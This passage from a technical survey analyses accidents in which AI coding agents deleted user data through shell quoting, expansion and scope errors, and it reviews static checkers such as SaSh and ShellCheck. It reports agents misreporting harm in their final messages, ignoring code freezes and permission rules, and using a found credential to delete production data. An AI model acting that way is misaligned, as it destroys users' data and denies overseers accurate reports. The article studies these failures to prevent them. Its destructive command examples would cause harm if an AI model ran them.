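As with the bug datasets, the 27 reports of incorrect tool use can't show how common the error is, because none of these collections counts the commands that did no harm. The 97 reports about Claude Code also don't show that it is more dangerous than its competitors, because popular products with public issue pages attract more reports. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems, which cannot be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

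Misreadings that cause only an error message are also unlikely to appear in the reports, so the 27 cases are the more harmful part of a larger set of errors.

Tests with a known number of runs can provide rates. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks. This figure covers only one type of misbehaviour, and an unwanted change to a file is not always harmful. Logs of everyday work could also provide rates. *Wink* (2026) bases its categories of misbehaviour on such logs from a company and on developers' feedback.

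Reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared each of their 253 records with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources, including one that attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an agent, when the broadcaster's investigation had found human error. Causes are harder still to establish. When another language model labelled the 72 harmful incidents again without seeing the original labels, it chose a different cause for 17 of them. A similar rate of disagreement would make a count as small as 27 quite uncertain.

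### Testing what the agent knew

Reports often include the destructive command but little of the session before it, so they rarely show what the agent believed. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for the missing record. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

These experiments ran current models in offline reconstructions of 96 of the incidents. In one reconstruction, a project's tests share a database with a live website, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work erases the site's records. Each incident also had a control version that removed the hazard, in this example by giving the tests a temporary database.

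The transcripts alone didn't show what the agents knew. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with two models, the agent had already read a tool output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. Wang and colleagues therefore took incidents in which the model had repeatedly caused harm and added a note after each tool output. When the note gave only the relevant fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions. When the note also stated the consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database, harm fell to 1 session in 40. The other four models improved less, but neutral notes of the same length left harm at 83% or more for every model.

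This is strong evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least, often did not work out what its command would do, even when it had the facts. It is also much better evidence of misreading than a report, because only the information given to the agent changed.

Wang and colleagues also replayed the harmful step in 208 sessions, changing one detail at a time. A warning about the hazard at least halved the rate of harm in 78 sessions (38%), which suggests the agent had not understood the danger. In another 42 (20%), the agent kept causing harm despite the warning, and no other change helped. These percentages don't apply directly to the 290 reports, because the reconstructions also include malicious software and other attacks, where the missing knowledge wasn't always about what a tool does.

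## Individual accidents, sorted by type of misuse

Some accident reports include the exact command, so readers can compare what the agent intended with what the tool did. When Gemini CLI lost files in July 2025, it had left out a check, which is the most common error in MUC. Most of the other accidents below fit MUC poorly. In these, the agent chose a suitable command, but the shell changed its argument before it ran, or the command affected more than the agent assumed.

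### Moves into a missing folder

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm according to Slashdot, asked it to rename a folder of coding experiments and move the contents into a new folder. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. That plan would have worked, but the `mkdir` command failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, and the agent carried on as though the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files.

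A move command puts a file into the destination directory if that directory exists, but renames the file to the destination name if nothing has that name. The table shows what happens to three files, `a`, `b` and `c`, when an agent tries to move them into a folder called `new` that it failed to create.

| Step | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Create `new` | An empty folder | An error; nothing called `new` exists |
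| Move `a` to `new` | The folder contains `a` | `a` becomes a file called `new` |
| Move `b` to `new` | The folder contains `a` and `b` | `b` replaces that file, and the contents of `a` are lost |
| Move `c` to `new` | The folder contains all three | `c` replaces that file, and only its contents survive |

Each of these moves can return an exit status of zero, because renaming a file is a normal use of the command. The agent apparently believed that the folder existed and that a successful move put a file inside it. It later wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. A reader quoted this message under Gupta's write-up, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent was probably wrong about the moves, which succeeded as renames.

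It is unclear whether `mkdir` reported an error that the agent overlooked or the harness never passed one on. Either way, the agent could have checked that the directory existed before moving anything. On Unix-like systems, it could also have put a slash after the destination, as in `mv a new/`, which makes the move fail if the directory doesn't exist.

In MUC's terms this is a missing condition, because the agent didn't check that the destination was a directory. Someone classifying the accident could also call it missing exception handling, because the agent didn't respond when `mkdir` failed. Both labels fit, and either safeguard would have saved the files.

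Zhong and colleagues list a similar accident with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work. The agent copied a user's files with `cp -a` and then deleted the originals. But the files were zero-byte placeholders, which Apple's iCloud leaves on a disk when it keeps the contents online. The copies were therefore empty, and the deletion destroyed 110 legal documents. This is also a missing condition, but here the agent would have had to check that the copies had contents. Checking the exit status would not have helped, because `cp` can copy an empty file without error.

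### A variable that became empty

The Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, keeps photographs and records of ancient inscriptions, temples and coins. On 19 July 2026, the director of its digital conservation project was using Claude Code to clear a web application's cache. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the agent's command erased about 15% of the society's archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

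The agent used `find` to search for directories with "ache" in their names, and had `find` run this for each one, with `{}` standing for the directory:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {}`

The agent evidently expected the following steps:

1. `find` starts a new shell and passes it the name of a cache directory.
2. The new shell stores that name in the variable `$1`.
3. The new shell puts the name into the `rm` command and deletes everything inside that directory.

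However, the agent had written the new shell's instructions in double quotes. A shell expands variables inside double quotes, so the original shell, which had no value for `$1`, replaced it with nothing before `find` started. The new shell therefore received `rm -rf ""/*`, which is equivalent to `rm -rf /*` and deletes everything in the root directory. Single quotes would have kept `$1` intact until the new shell ran.

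POSIX requires `rm` to refuse to delete the root directory itself. That rule gave no protection here because the shell expanded the wildcard into the names of the directories inside the root and passed only those names to `rm`. The agent had also added `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, so the output contained no warnings about the many files that `rm` failed to delete.

The command's ending, `_ {}`, is good evidence that the agent expected the new shell to fill in the variable. It passes the directory's name to that shell as `$1`, which would serve no purpose if the original shell filled in the variable first. The agent may still have known the rule about double quotes and made a slip, as people often do with nested quotation marks.

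Linux was running inside Windows through Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which makes the Windows drives available as directories under `/mnt`, so the deletion spread to the C: and D: drives. By default, WSL lets any Linux user change files on those drives. This is a likelier reason for the spread than elevated privileges, which The CyberSec Guru cites as a partial cause, because the agent's command ran `rm` as the web server's user, not as an administrator. The CyberSec Guru also claims that the command wiped live databases, which is harder to explain, since a web server's user can't normally delete a database server's files.

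The deletion lasted about four minutes. The agent noticed files disappearing and tried to stop the process, but the harness's safety classifier blocked it twice, apparently because stopping a running process looked like interference with the user's work. The director ended the deletion by shutting down WSL by hand.

The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, relies on the director's own report to Anthropic on GitHub, so its account of the damage and the blocked rescue is second-hand. The explanation of the command is more reliable, because anyone can confirm it by replacing `rm -rf` with `echo`, which prints the list of names without deleting anything.

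MUC offers only an awkward label for this accident, because the agent chose the wrong quotation marks and the command had no missing or redundant element. A coder could record a missing check on a value, since writing `${1:?}` in place of `$1` would have made the shell stop with an error when it found no value. That check would have prevented the damage, but it would not have cleared the cache, because the variable would still have been empty.

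According to a headline republished by Borecraft, a developer also lost a 700 GB home directory to a "fatal variable collision" while Claude was testing safeguards against deletion. This may be a related error, but a headline is not enough to classify it.

### A directory named "~"

In a shell command, an unquoted tilde at the start of a path stands for the user's home directory. A tilde is also a legal character in a file name, so a directory can be called "~".

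Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a GitHub report from November 2025 in which Claude Code created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory, and `rm` deleted the user's files. Either `rm -rf ./~` or `rm -rf '~'` would have deleted only the unwanted directory.

The agent was trying to delete an unwanted directory named "~" and wrote the name correctly, but it seems to have assumed that `rm` would receive that name unchanged. The opposite mistake may have created the directory. Many file-writing tools treat a tilde as an ordinary character, so an agent that uses such a tool to write to `~/notes.txt` can create a directory called "~" inside the project.

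Zhong and colleagues include the same GitHub report in their collection but summarise the command differently, as `rm -rf *`. That command would not have reached the home directory through the tilde, because a shell does not expand a tilde that comes from a wildcard. It could have reached the home directory if the agent had first run `cd ~` to try to enter the unwanted directory, misreading the tilde one step earlier. The collection also includes a separate report in which an agent tried to delete a file called "~" but deleted the home directory because it had not escaped the tilde. Zhong and colleagues classify that report as incorrect tool use.

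A similar problem arises on Windows with the name `nul`, which is reserved for a device that discards whatever a program writes to it, like `/dev/null` on Unix. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which Claude Code used Unix-style redirection on Windows and created files called "nul" that the user couldn't delete by ordinary means. In another report, the agent OpenCode ran `rmdir` on that name and deleted all the project folders on a K: drive.

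In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reports that Cursor ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`, which deletes the home directory, while helping with a web demo in August 2025. The deletion command is the same as in Docker's account, but fegome90-cmd doesn't mention a directory called "~", and nobody has established why Cursor ran the command.

In December 2025, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` when a user asked it to clean up an old project. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later analysis of the log, according to which the agent "accidentally included" the home directory. Docker suggests several reasons, including that the agent used `~/` as a harmless separator, but has no evidence for any of them. If the agent knew what the tilde meant, the shell expanded it as expected, and the mistake was giving `rm` the wrong argument.

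Neither error fits MUC well. A coder could say that the agent with the unwanted directory should have checked where the path led, but this again describes a precaution rather than the mistake. The extra `~/` is redundant, but MUC does not treat arguments as usage elements. A coder could record it as a redundant parameter under Wei and colleagues' scheme for deep-learning libraries.

### Windows drives and escaped quotation marks

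Two users of the coding agent Cursor published detailed logs of similar accidents in the summer of 2026. In June, a user asked the agent to move a project folder from the C: drive to the D: drive. The move worked. The agent then decided to remove the old folder, which was now empty, and ran a command of this form:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"<folder>\""`

`cmd /c` starts the older Windows command shell, `rmdir` removes a directory, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The command deleted about 200 GB from the C: drive, according to the bug report *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

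This log contains unusually strong evidence of a misreading. The agent submitted the command with the description "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", so it predicted the effect wrongly before the call. After seeing the result, it wrote in its next internal note that `rmdir` had deleted the root of the C: drive because of a problem with quotation marks.

The other accident happened on 28 July. *Agent Shell* (Aleksey_Nm, 2026) reports that Cursor, running the model Grok 4.5, tried to delete one temporary folder with a command of the same form. Windows recorded about 210,000 file deletions on the D: drive in roughly 40 seconds.

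In that case the agent also misread the result. It received an exit status of 32 and a note that the temporary folder still existed, and concluded that the clean-up had failed. But the error messages named folders all over the drive that the command should never have touched, including `\System Volume Information`. The deletion had already finished, so this mistake did not destroy any more files, but it could have if the agent had repeated the command.

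Cursor's staff confirmed in both cases that this nesting of quotation marks can send the deletion to the wrong place. They did not explain the mechanism in detail, and Aleksey_Nm suspected that working inside the folder being deleted had contributed. The logs are consistent with a simpler explanation, provided that the harness first passed the command to PowerShell, the newer Windows shell:

1. The agent wrote `\"` to include a quotation mark inside a quoted string. This works in Unix shells, but PowerShell uses a backtick for this purpose and treats a backslash as an ordinary character.
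2. PowerShell therefore ended the string at the inner quotation mark and passed on `rmdir /s /q \`, with the folder's path as a separate argument.
3. A single backslash stands for the root of the current drive, so `rmdir` began there.

The error messages in both logs list paths that begin with a backslash and have no drive letter, as they would if `rmdir` had received `\`. Both deletions also occurred on the drive that held the project. Under this explanation, the agent applied one shell's quoting rule to another shell.

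The mistake has occurred with several agents. Gizmochina (2026) describes a clean-up script by OpenAI's Codex that emptied a user's F: drive after a similar conflict between PowerShell and `cmd`. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the agent used the same nested form after a user typed only "sync".

In the June accident, the agent did not need `/s`. Without it, `rmdir` removes only empty directories, so the command would have deleted the old folder, which was empty, if the path had arrived intact, and would have failed on the root of the drive if it had not. Adding `/s` bypassed this built-in check, as an agent also does when it adds `-rf` to `rm` out of habit.

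A coder using MUC could call `cmd /c` redundant, since PowerShell can delete a directory itself. Removing the extra shell would not have corrected the underlying mistake, though, which was about how a shell reads special characters. PowerShell's own command has a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Cursor used `Remove-Item` on a path that contained square brackets. PowerShell interprets these as a wildcard unless the caller asks for the literal path, and the command wiped an F: drive instead of a nested project directory.

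### A storage volume that held more than the agent assumed

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with one request to Railway, its cloud provider.

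The agent was working in staging, the environment where a company tests changes before customers see them. When its credentials didn't match, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage. It searched for a token, a digital key that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to bubbles.town, the company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted the backups.

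The agent later explained that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only", according to Analytics Insight. The volume held live data. If the explanation is accurate, the agent misunderstood what its request would delete. But the agent gave this explanation only after the deletion, when Crane's team confronted it, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot itself.

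It is less clear that the agent misunderstood the token. It tried to use the token to delete a volume, so it must have thought that this might work. According to The Verge, the people at PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed. The agent may have assumed that the token was valid only for staging, but its explanation refers to the volume.

PocketOS eventually got its data back, so the damage was less permanent than the first reports suggested. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Railway changed its service to delay deletions, according to Particle.news.

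The request had a valid token and named an existing volume, so it met Railway's requirements and would not count as a misuse under MUBench's contract test. It did break the project's explicit rule against destructive actions without permission, which is a constraint from outside the tool. A coder who accepts such constraints could label the deletion a redundant call, in MUC's sense of a forbidden call, or a missing check of which environment the volume served. Neither label shows that the agent thought it was deleting something smaller.

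The agent also broke a rule requiring it to ask first, which complicates the case further. If it had obeyed, a person might have caught the mistake. But the misreading may also have been necessary for the accident, if the agent would not have deleted data it knew was live. Replaying the incident with the agent told that the data was live could test this. Wang and colleagues ran similar replays of other accidents.

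A clearer example of wrong scope involves a Windows junction, a link that makes one directory appear inside another. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the loss to a junction that led the agent to misjudge where a directory ended. The account is hard to check because the original Reddit post no longer exists.

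Zhong and colleagues list an independent case in which Claude Code, while removing working copies of a project, followed the junctions inside them and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile. In both cases, the agent could have given the correct path and still reached files elsewhere. An agent that expects every Windows tool to leave a link's target alone, as `rm -r` does, will sometimes be wrong.

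In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. The accident resembles the PocketOS one but has a simpler explanation. The user had declared a code freeze, a period in which the agent was to change nothing, and the agent ran destructive commands anyway. The cause differs from that of the 2025 Gemini CLI accident, which the AI Incident Database lists as similar. Gemini CLI's agent got the commands wrong while carrying out its user's request. Replit's agent would have broken its instructions even if it had understood its commands perfectly, so a better description of those commands would probably not have prevented the loss.

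### Categories that MUC lacks

A coder could call nearly all these accidents missing conditions, because an agent can always check a little more before it deletes something. But then the label would no longer help anyone choose a remedy. Checking for a folder would have solved Gemini CLI's problem completely, whereas the Mythic Society's command needed different quotation marks. Three additional categories would separate these cases:

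- **Wrong argument:** the agent writes an argument that names the wrong object or option, and the tool receives it as the agent intended. The remedy is to change the argument. The extra `~/` of December 2025 belongs here if the agent knew what the tilde meant.
- **Wrong expansion:** the agent writes a suitable name or variable, but a shell turns it into something else before the tool receives it. The remedy is to quote or escape it correctly.
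- **Wrong scope:** the tool receives the intended argument, but its effect reaches further than the agent expected. The remedy is to find out what the argument covers, or to use a tool with a narrower effect.

To tell these errors apart, a coder can first compare the arguments the tool received with the ones the agent meant to give it. If they differ, the error is a wrong expansion. If they match, the coder can ask whether the agent had the wrong object in mind or misjudged how much the right one contained.

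Wrong argument is the least novel of the three types, since FUM and Wei and colleagues' scheme already cover errors in parameters. Wrong expansion is more specific to shells. A Java program passes a variable's value directly to a method, with no intermediate step that might turn one file name into a list of others. Keeping the two types separate is useful in practice, even though `rm` receives a wrong argument in both cases. An agent could know everything in the manual for `rm` and still make the Mythic Society mistake, because the relevant rule belongs to the shell.

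Wrong scope needs a narrower definition here than in Zhong and colleagues' survey. As a type of misreading, it should include only cases where the agent did more than it expected to do. This makes wrong scope the hardest category to assign, because the command rarely shows what the agent expected.

A classification of agent accidents also needs the "wrong call" category that Amann and colleagues dropped from MUBench's first scheme. Many harnesses offer one tool that edits part of a file and another that replaces the whole file. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which the coding agent Cline used the replacement tool on a credentials file, leaving one variable and erasing all the others. As with `mkdir()` and `mkdirs()`, MUC's labels would not show the apparent confusion between two similar tools.

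Adding categories calls for caution because nobody has tested whether people sorting the accidents independently would agree on them, and finer distinctions usually produce more disagreement. The accidents here are also a selected group. Wrong expansions are probably overrepresented, because a quoting error is visible in the command and easy to explain afterwards, while a false belief about scope may leave no trace.

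Some reports cannot be sorted by type of misuse. In October 2025, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on a Linux system, starting from the root directory. Docker blames the way a command expanded, but Zhong and colleagues note that the logs did not capture the exact command, so the cause could have been a wrong expansion, a wrong argument or something else.

In the table, "strong" evidence means a first-hand log contains both the command and a sign of what the agent expected before running it.

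| Accident | Apparent misreading | MUC category and fit | Better category | Evidence of the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The new folder existed, and successful moves put files into it | Missing condition or missing exception handling; good fit | None needed | Moderate: the user published a session log, but the agent explained itself only afterwards |
| Claude Cowork, iCloud files | A successful copy preserved the documents' contents | Missing condition; good fit | None needed | Limited: a short summary of a user's report |
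| Mythic Society, July 2026 | `$1` would keep its meaning until the new shell ran | Missing condition; forced | Wrong expansion | Moderate: the command shows the intention, but the account is second-hand |
| Directory named "~", November 2025 | `rm` would receive the tilde as an ordinary name | Missing condition; forced | Wrong expansion | Moderate: the purpose is clear, but accounts of the command differ |
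| Extra `~/`, December 2025 | Unknown; the agent may not have misread anything | Redundant element, but MUC does not cover arguments | Wrong argument | Weak: the command survives, but not the reason for it |
| Cursor, C: drive, June 2026 | A backslash would protect the inner quotation marks | Redundant call to `cmd`; forced | Wrong expansion | Strong: a first-hand log with the agent's prediction |
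| Cursor, D: drive, July 2026 | The same, and the error messages meant only a failed clean-up | Redundant call to `cmd`; forced | Wrong expansion | Moderate to strong: a first-hand log, but no published prediction |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The volume contained only staging data | Redundant call or missing condition; forced | Wrong scope, along with a broken instruction | Limited: the agent's explanation after the event |
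| Windows junction, September 2026 | The deletion would stay inside the test copy | Missing condition; forced | Wrong scope | Weak: press reports of a deleted post |
| Replit, July 2025 | None needed to explain the deletion | Redundant call, in the sense of a forbidden one | Broken instruction | No clear sign of a misreading |

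## Static analysis of shell commands

Several of the commands in these accidents were already destructive when the agent wrote them, so a program that applied the shell's rules could have predicted the damage without running anything. Researchers have built such programs for scripts written by people. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues tested SaSh, an analyser that works out what a script would do to files, on 116 known bugs. It found 115. ShellCheck, the standard checker for shell scripts, looks for suspicious text and found 42.

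### Why the shell is hard to analyse

A checker for Java can tell from the source code which method a line calls and how many arguments it passes. In a shell script, both can depend on expansion, in which the shell replaces variables with their values and embedded commands with their output while the script is running. The shell then splits unquoted results at spaces. If a script sets `X="my path/"` and runs `rm $X`, `rm` receives two arguments, `my` and `path/`, and tries to delete both. In 2011, a stray space in an installer for Nvidia graphics drivers caused it to delete `/usr`, a directory that a Linux system needs to run.

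Shell scripts do most of their work by calling separate programs such as `rm`, which may be written in another language and available only as compiled files. A checker that reads the script can't determine what `rm` does unless it also has a description of `rm`.

The third obstacle is that a command's effect depends on the state of the disk. `rm a b c` can fail on any subset of its three files, which gives eight possible outcomes, and a script normally continues after a failure. A checker that warned whenever some state of the disk could make a command dangerous would warn about nearly every use of `rm`.

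### The Steam deletion bug

In January 2015, users of the Steam game platform reported that its Linux updater had deleted every file they had permission to change. The script was supposed to empty its own directory before installing a new version. The first of these two lines finds the directory, and the second, 342 lines later, empties it:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

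The result depended on how the user started the script.

| Step | Started as `/opt/steam/update.sh` | Started as `update.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `$0` holds the path that started the script | `/opt/steam/update.sh` | `update.sh` |
| `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it | `/opt/steam` | `update.sh`, because there is no slash |
| `cd` tries to enter that directory | Succeeds | Fails, because `update.sh` is a file |
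| `echo $PWD` prints the current directory | `/opt/steam` | Does not run, because `&&` requires `cd` to succeed |
| `STEAMROOT` receives the printed text | `/opt/steam` | Nothing |
| `rm -rf` deletes | Everything in `/opt/steam` | Everything in `/` that the user can change |

The last step is the same as in the Mythic Society accident, where an empty variable before `/*` also made `rm` target the root directory. In MUC's terms, the Steam script has a missing condition because it never checked that `STEAMROOT` had a value.

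### Matching patterns with ShellCheck

ShellCheck is a linter, a static checker that compares code with a list of known risky patterns. About 65% of the most popular shell projects on GitHub use it, according to *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025). The 2015 version gave no relevant warning about the Steam script. ShellCheck's developers later added a rule, and newer versions flag an `rm` command in which a slash follows a variable. These versions suggest writing `"${STEAMROOT:?}"`, which stops the script with an error if the variable is empty.

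This rule looks only at the `rm` line, so a programmer can defeat it by moving one character. Suppose the slash goes at the end of the first line instead:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)/"`

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*`

If `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` now contains a single slash and the script deletes the same files as before, but ShellCheck gives no warning because no slash follows the variable in the `rm` line. ShellCheck also warns unnecessarily if the programmer keeps the original `rm` line but runs it only when `STEAMROOT` is not empty, which makes the script safe from this bug.

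Lazarek, Jung and colleagues give two attempted repairs that differ by one character. One deletes the files only if `STEAMROOT` is *not* the root directory, and the other only if it *is*. ShellCheck cannot distinguish the good repair from the disastrous one.

Lazarek and colleagues measured how common these problems are in 61 scripts with 116 known bugs. They also rewrote the bugs that ShellCheck had found, without changing what the scripts did.

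| Test | ShellCheck | SaSh |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 42 of 116 | 115 of 116 |
| Rewritten bugs found | 0 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| Warnings that remained after a correct fix | 7 | 0 |

The count of 42 favors ShellCheck because the researchers accepted any related warning. Eighteen of the 42 come from one database backup script, whose author had marked comments with `//`, as in C, instead of `#`. For the second row, the researchers chose rewritings that ShellCheck would miss, so the zero shows that the rules are easy to evade but does not measure how often people or agents evade them by accident.

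### Counting words and checking policies

Mazurak and Zdancewic built an earlier alternative to pattern matching in 2007. Their program, which Mazurak and Zdancewic, in *ABASH*, describe as a simulation of the script, tracks how many words each argument could become after expansion. The label of an argument is a set that may contain 0, 1 and 2+ (two or more). When a script joins two pieces of text with labels e₁ and e₂, the label of the result is

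e₁ ⊕ e₂ = {max(n₁, n₂) : n₁ in e₁, n₂ in e₂}

One of ABash's test scripts, from a tool for managing disk images, runs `rm -rf $IMAGE/var/tmp`, and part of `$IMAGE` comes from the user. If the user supplies `a /home b`, the command deletes `/home`. ABash gives an unquoted unknown variable the label {0, 1, 2+} and the fixed text `/var/tmp` the label {1}. The combined label is {1, 2+}, so the path may split into several. ABash assumes that a programmer who joins pieces into one path wants one path, and warns when it can't rule out a split.

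ABash found real bugs of this kind in 20 of 49 scripts from public software collections, and none in 60 startup scripts from the Ubuntu Linux distribution. It gave false warnings about splitting for 11 scripts in each group. A second type of warning, that an argument might begin with a dash and so act as an option, was much less useful. It appeared for 70 of the 109 scripts and often made the other warnings hard to find.

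ABash would not have found the Steam bug, because a quoted variable always counts as one word, even when it is empty, and ABash does not track which files a command affects.

The CoLiS project tracked files in its analysis of Debian, a Linux distribution with more than 28,000 scripts that run with administrator rights when someone installs, updates or removes a software package. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues checked these scripts against Debian's written policy. They found over 150 violations and reported them to the developers, who had fixed more than half by the time the paper appeared. One bug report the paper cites concerns a script that may fail partway without undoing a change.

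Debian's policy states what an installation script may do, so the CoLiS researchers did not have to guess what each script's author wanted. Most checkers have no such policy to work from. A company could write a similar one for its agents.

### Working out what a script does

CoLiS, Shseer and SaSh all use symbolic execution, which simulates a program with placeholders for unknown values. Where the program could take either of two paths, the analyser can follow both and record the condition for each. It then gives these conditions to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once.

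The simulation needs exact rules for the shell itself. The POSIX standard is ambiguous in places, and popular shells differ from it in small ways. Greenberg and Blatt addressed this problem in 2019 with Smoosh, a formal definition of the POSIX shell that a computer can execute.

Narsipur's *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* describes how Shseer represents a disk whose contents are unknown. Its symbolic file state is a map that marks each location as a file, a directory or absent. The map names only the locations the script mentions, and one placeholder in each directory stands for everything else there. When a script runs `rm /etc/*`, Shseer adds the condition that every entry in `/etc` is a file, since plain `rm` can't delete directories, and then marks the entries as absent.

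SaSh, whose developers include Narsipur, uses a simpler map from paths to states. It finds the Steam bug as follows:

1. It treats the result of `${0%/*}` as an unknown string.
2. It follows two paths, one in which `cd` succeeds and one in which it fails.
3. On the first path, `STEAMROOT` equals the current directory. On the second, it is empty.
4. It looks up the specification for `rm -rf`, which states that the paths in the arguments no longer exist afterwards.
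5. On the second path, the command deletes `/*`, which breaks SaSh's rule against deleting critical paths.

Moving the slash makes no difference to this analysis, because `rm` receives the same argument. One correct fix is to run `rm` only when `STEAMROOT` is not empty. The solver then rules out the second path, because it would need the variable to be both empty and not empty.

A search for contradictions can also reveal errors that delete nothing important. In an example by Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, a script runs `rm -r "$1"` and then `cat "$1/config"`. The first command makes the directory absent, but the second needs a file inside it, so the second must fail. SaSh looks for eight kinds of error:

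| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting a critical path | `rm -rf "$HOME"` |
| Dangerous splitting | `rm -rf /usr/$1`, where `$1` may contain a space |
| Data loss | `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, where the second move can overwrite the first file |
| A command that must fail | `rm a.txt; cat a.txt` |
| Mismatched input or output | `VAR=$(mv a b)`, although `mv` prints nothing to store |
| Missing command | Calling a program only after a test shows that it is not installed |
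| Undefined name | `cd "$UNBOUND"`, where nothing sets the variable |
| Faulty control flow | A condition that is always true, or a loop that never ends |

To detect data loss, SaSh records whether any command has read each file. If a script overwrites a file that no command has read, the file's contents may be permanently lost. SaSh used this method to find a bug in which a script moved many files to a destination that might not be a directory. Gemini CLI made the same mistake.

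The mismatched outputs are misreadings in the strict sense. Three of the 61 scripts stored the output of `mkdir` as though it were the path of the new directory, but `mkdir` normally prints nothing. MUC has no good category for this mistake, but a specification that includes a command's output makes the error easy to detect.

A false belief about the wording of a command's output is harder to catch. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues give an example in which a script searches the system's description of itself for a line starting with `desc`, but the line starts with `Description`. They propose specifying the form of each command's output so that a checker could detect that the search will never match.

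### Finding the dangerous path in time

The full Steam script has 83 explicit branching points before the dangerous `rm`. If each were an independent two-way choice, there would be 2⁸³ combinations, or about 10²⁵. SaSh uses two shortcuts to avoid exploring them all.

SaSh treats each command as successful unless the script itself tests for failure. It also makes a first pass that follows only the riskier side of each branch, meaning the side with more destructive commands. With these shortcuts, SaSh found the Steam bug in 4.8 seconds. In a Debian installation script, the fatal `rm -rf` comes 276 lines after the error that causes it, with a loop of 20 alternatives in between. SaSh found that bug within 30 seconds, but without the first pass it still had not found the bug after an hour.

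Because SaSh assumes that commands succeed, it would probably miss the failed backup in the earlier example `pg_backup shop > shop.sql; dropdb shop`, where the semicolon does not test for failure. It also assumes that a command without a specification has no effect. Shseer makes the same assumption by default, but a user can configure it to discard all its information about the files when it encounters an unknown command.

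### How far to trust the 115 of 116

SaSh's score is impressive, but the test favoured it. Lazarek and colleagues drew up the eight kinds of error by reviewing the same scripts they later used to test SaSh. Two of those scripts account for 30 of the 116 bugs.

Their claim of no false positives is narrower than it sounds. They checked whether SaSh's warning disappeared once a script contained the fix, and it always did. This shows that SaSh can tell a bug from its repair, but not how often it would interrupt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. The researchers also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts, which could have supplied a false-positive rate, but they reported only the running times. (It finished 77 of them within a second.)

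SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, which is better evidence that it works on new code. The projects had accepted 27 of the proposed fixes when the paper appeared. The researchers confirmed each bug by hand but did not report how many other warnings they dismissed.

Six of the 61 scripts come from reports of mistakes by Claude Code. SaSh found all eight bugs in them, taking at most 0.12 seconds per script. An agent's commands are often only a few lines long, so the combinations that slow down analysis of large scripts are rarely a problem. The survey of 290 reports includes an accident in which `rm -rf *` ran in the wrong folder after an interruption, and one of the six scripts appears to come from that accident.

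According to the report on another of the six cases, line breaks in the command were treated as spaces, which caused `rm -rf` to delete the wrong directories. A checker has to analyse the text that the shell receives, because the harness can turn a harmless command into a harmful one after the model writes it.

### Specifications from manuals and test runs

Experts wrote SaSh's specifications by hand, and SaSh covers only a small set of commands. Handwritten specifications can also be wrong. SaSh treats `rm -f` the same as plain `rm`, although `-f` makes the command succeed when the file is missing. SaSh could therefore wrongly warn that `rm -f` will fail on a file that an earlier line deleted.

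Caruca, the system by Lamprou and colleagues that generates specifications from manuals and test runs, produces a more accurate one for `rm`. Leaving out details that matter only for speeding up scripts, its entry for `rm -rf p` is:

*flags are {-r, -f} and p is a file, a directory or absent ⟹ afterwards p is absent and the exit status is 0*

The entry for plain `rm p` has a narrower condition:

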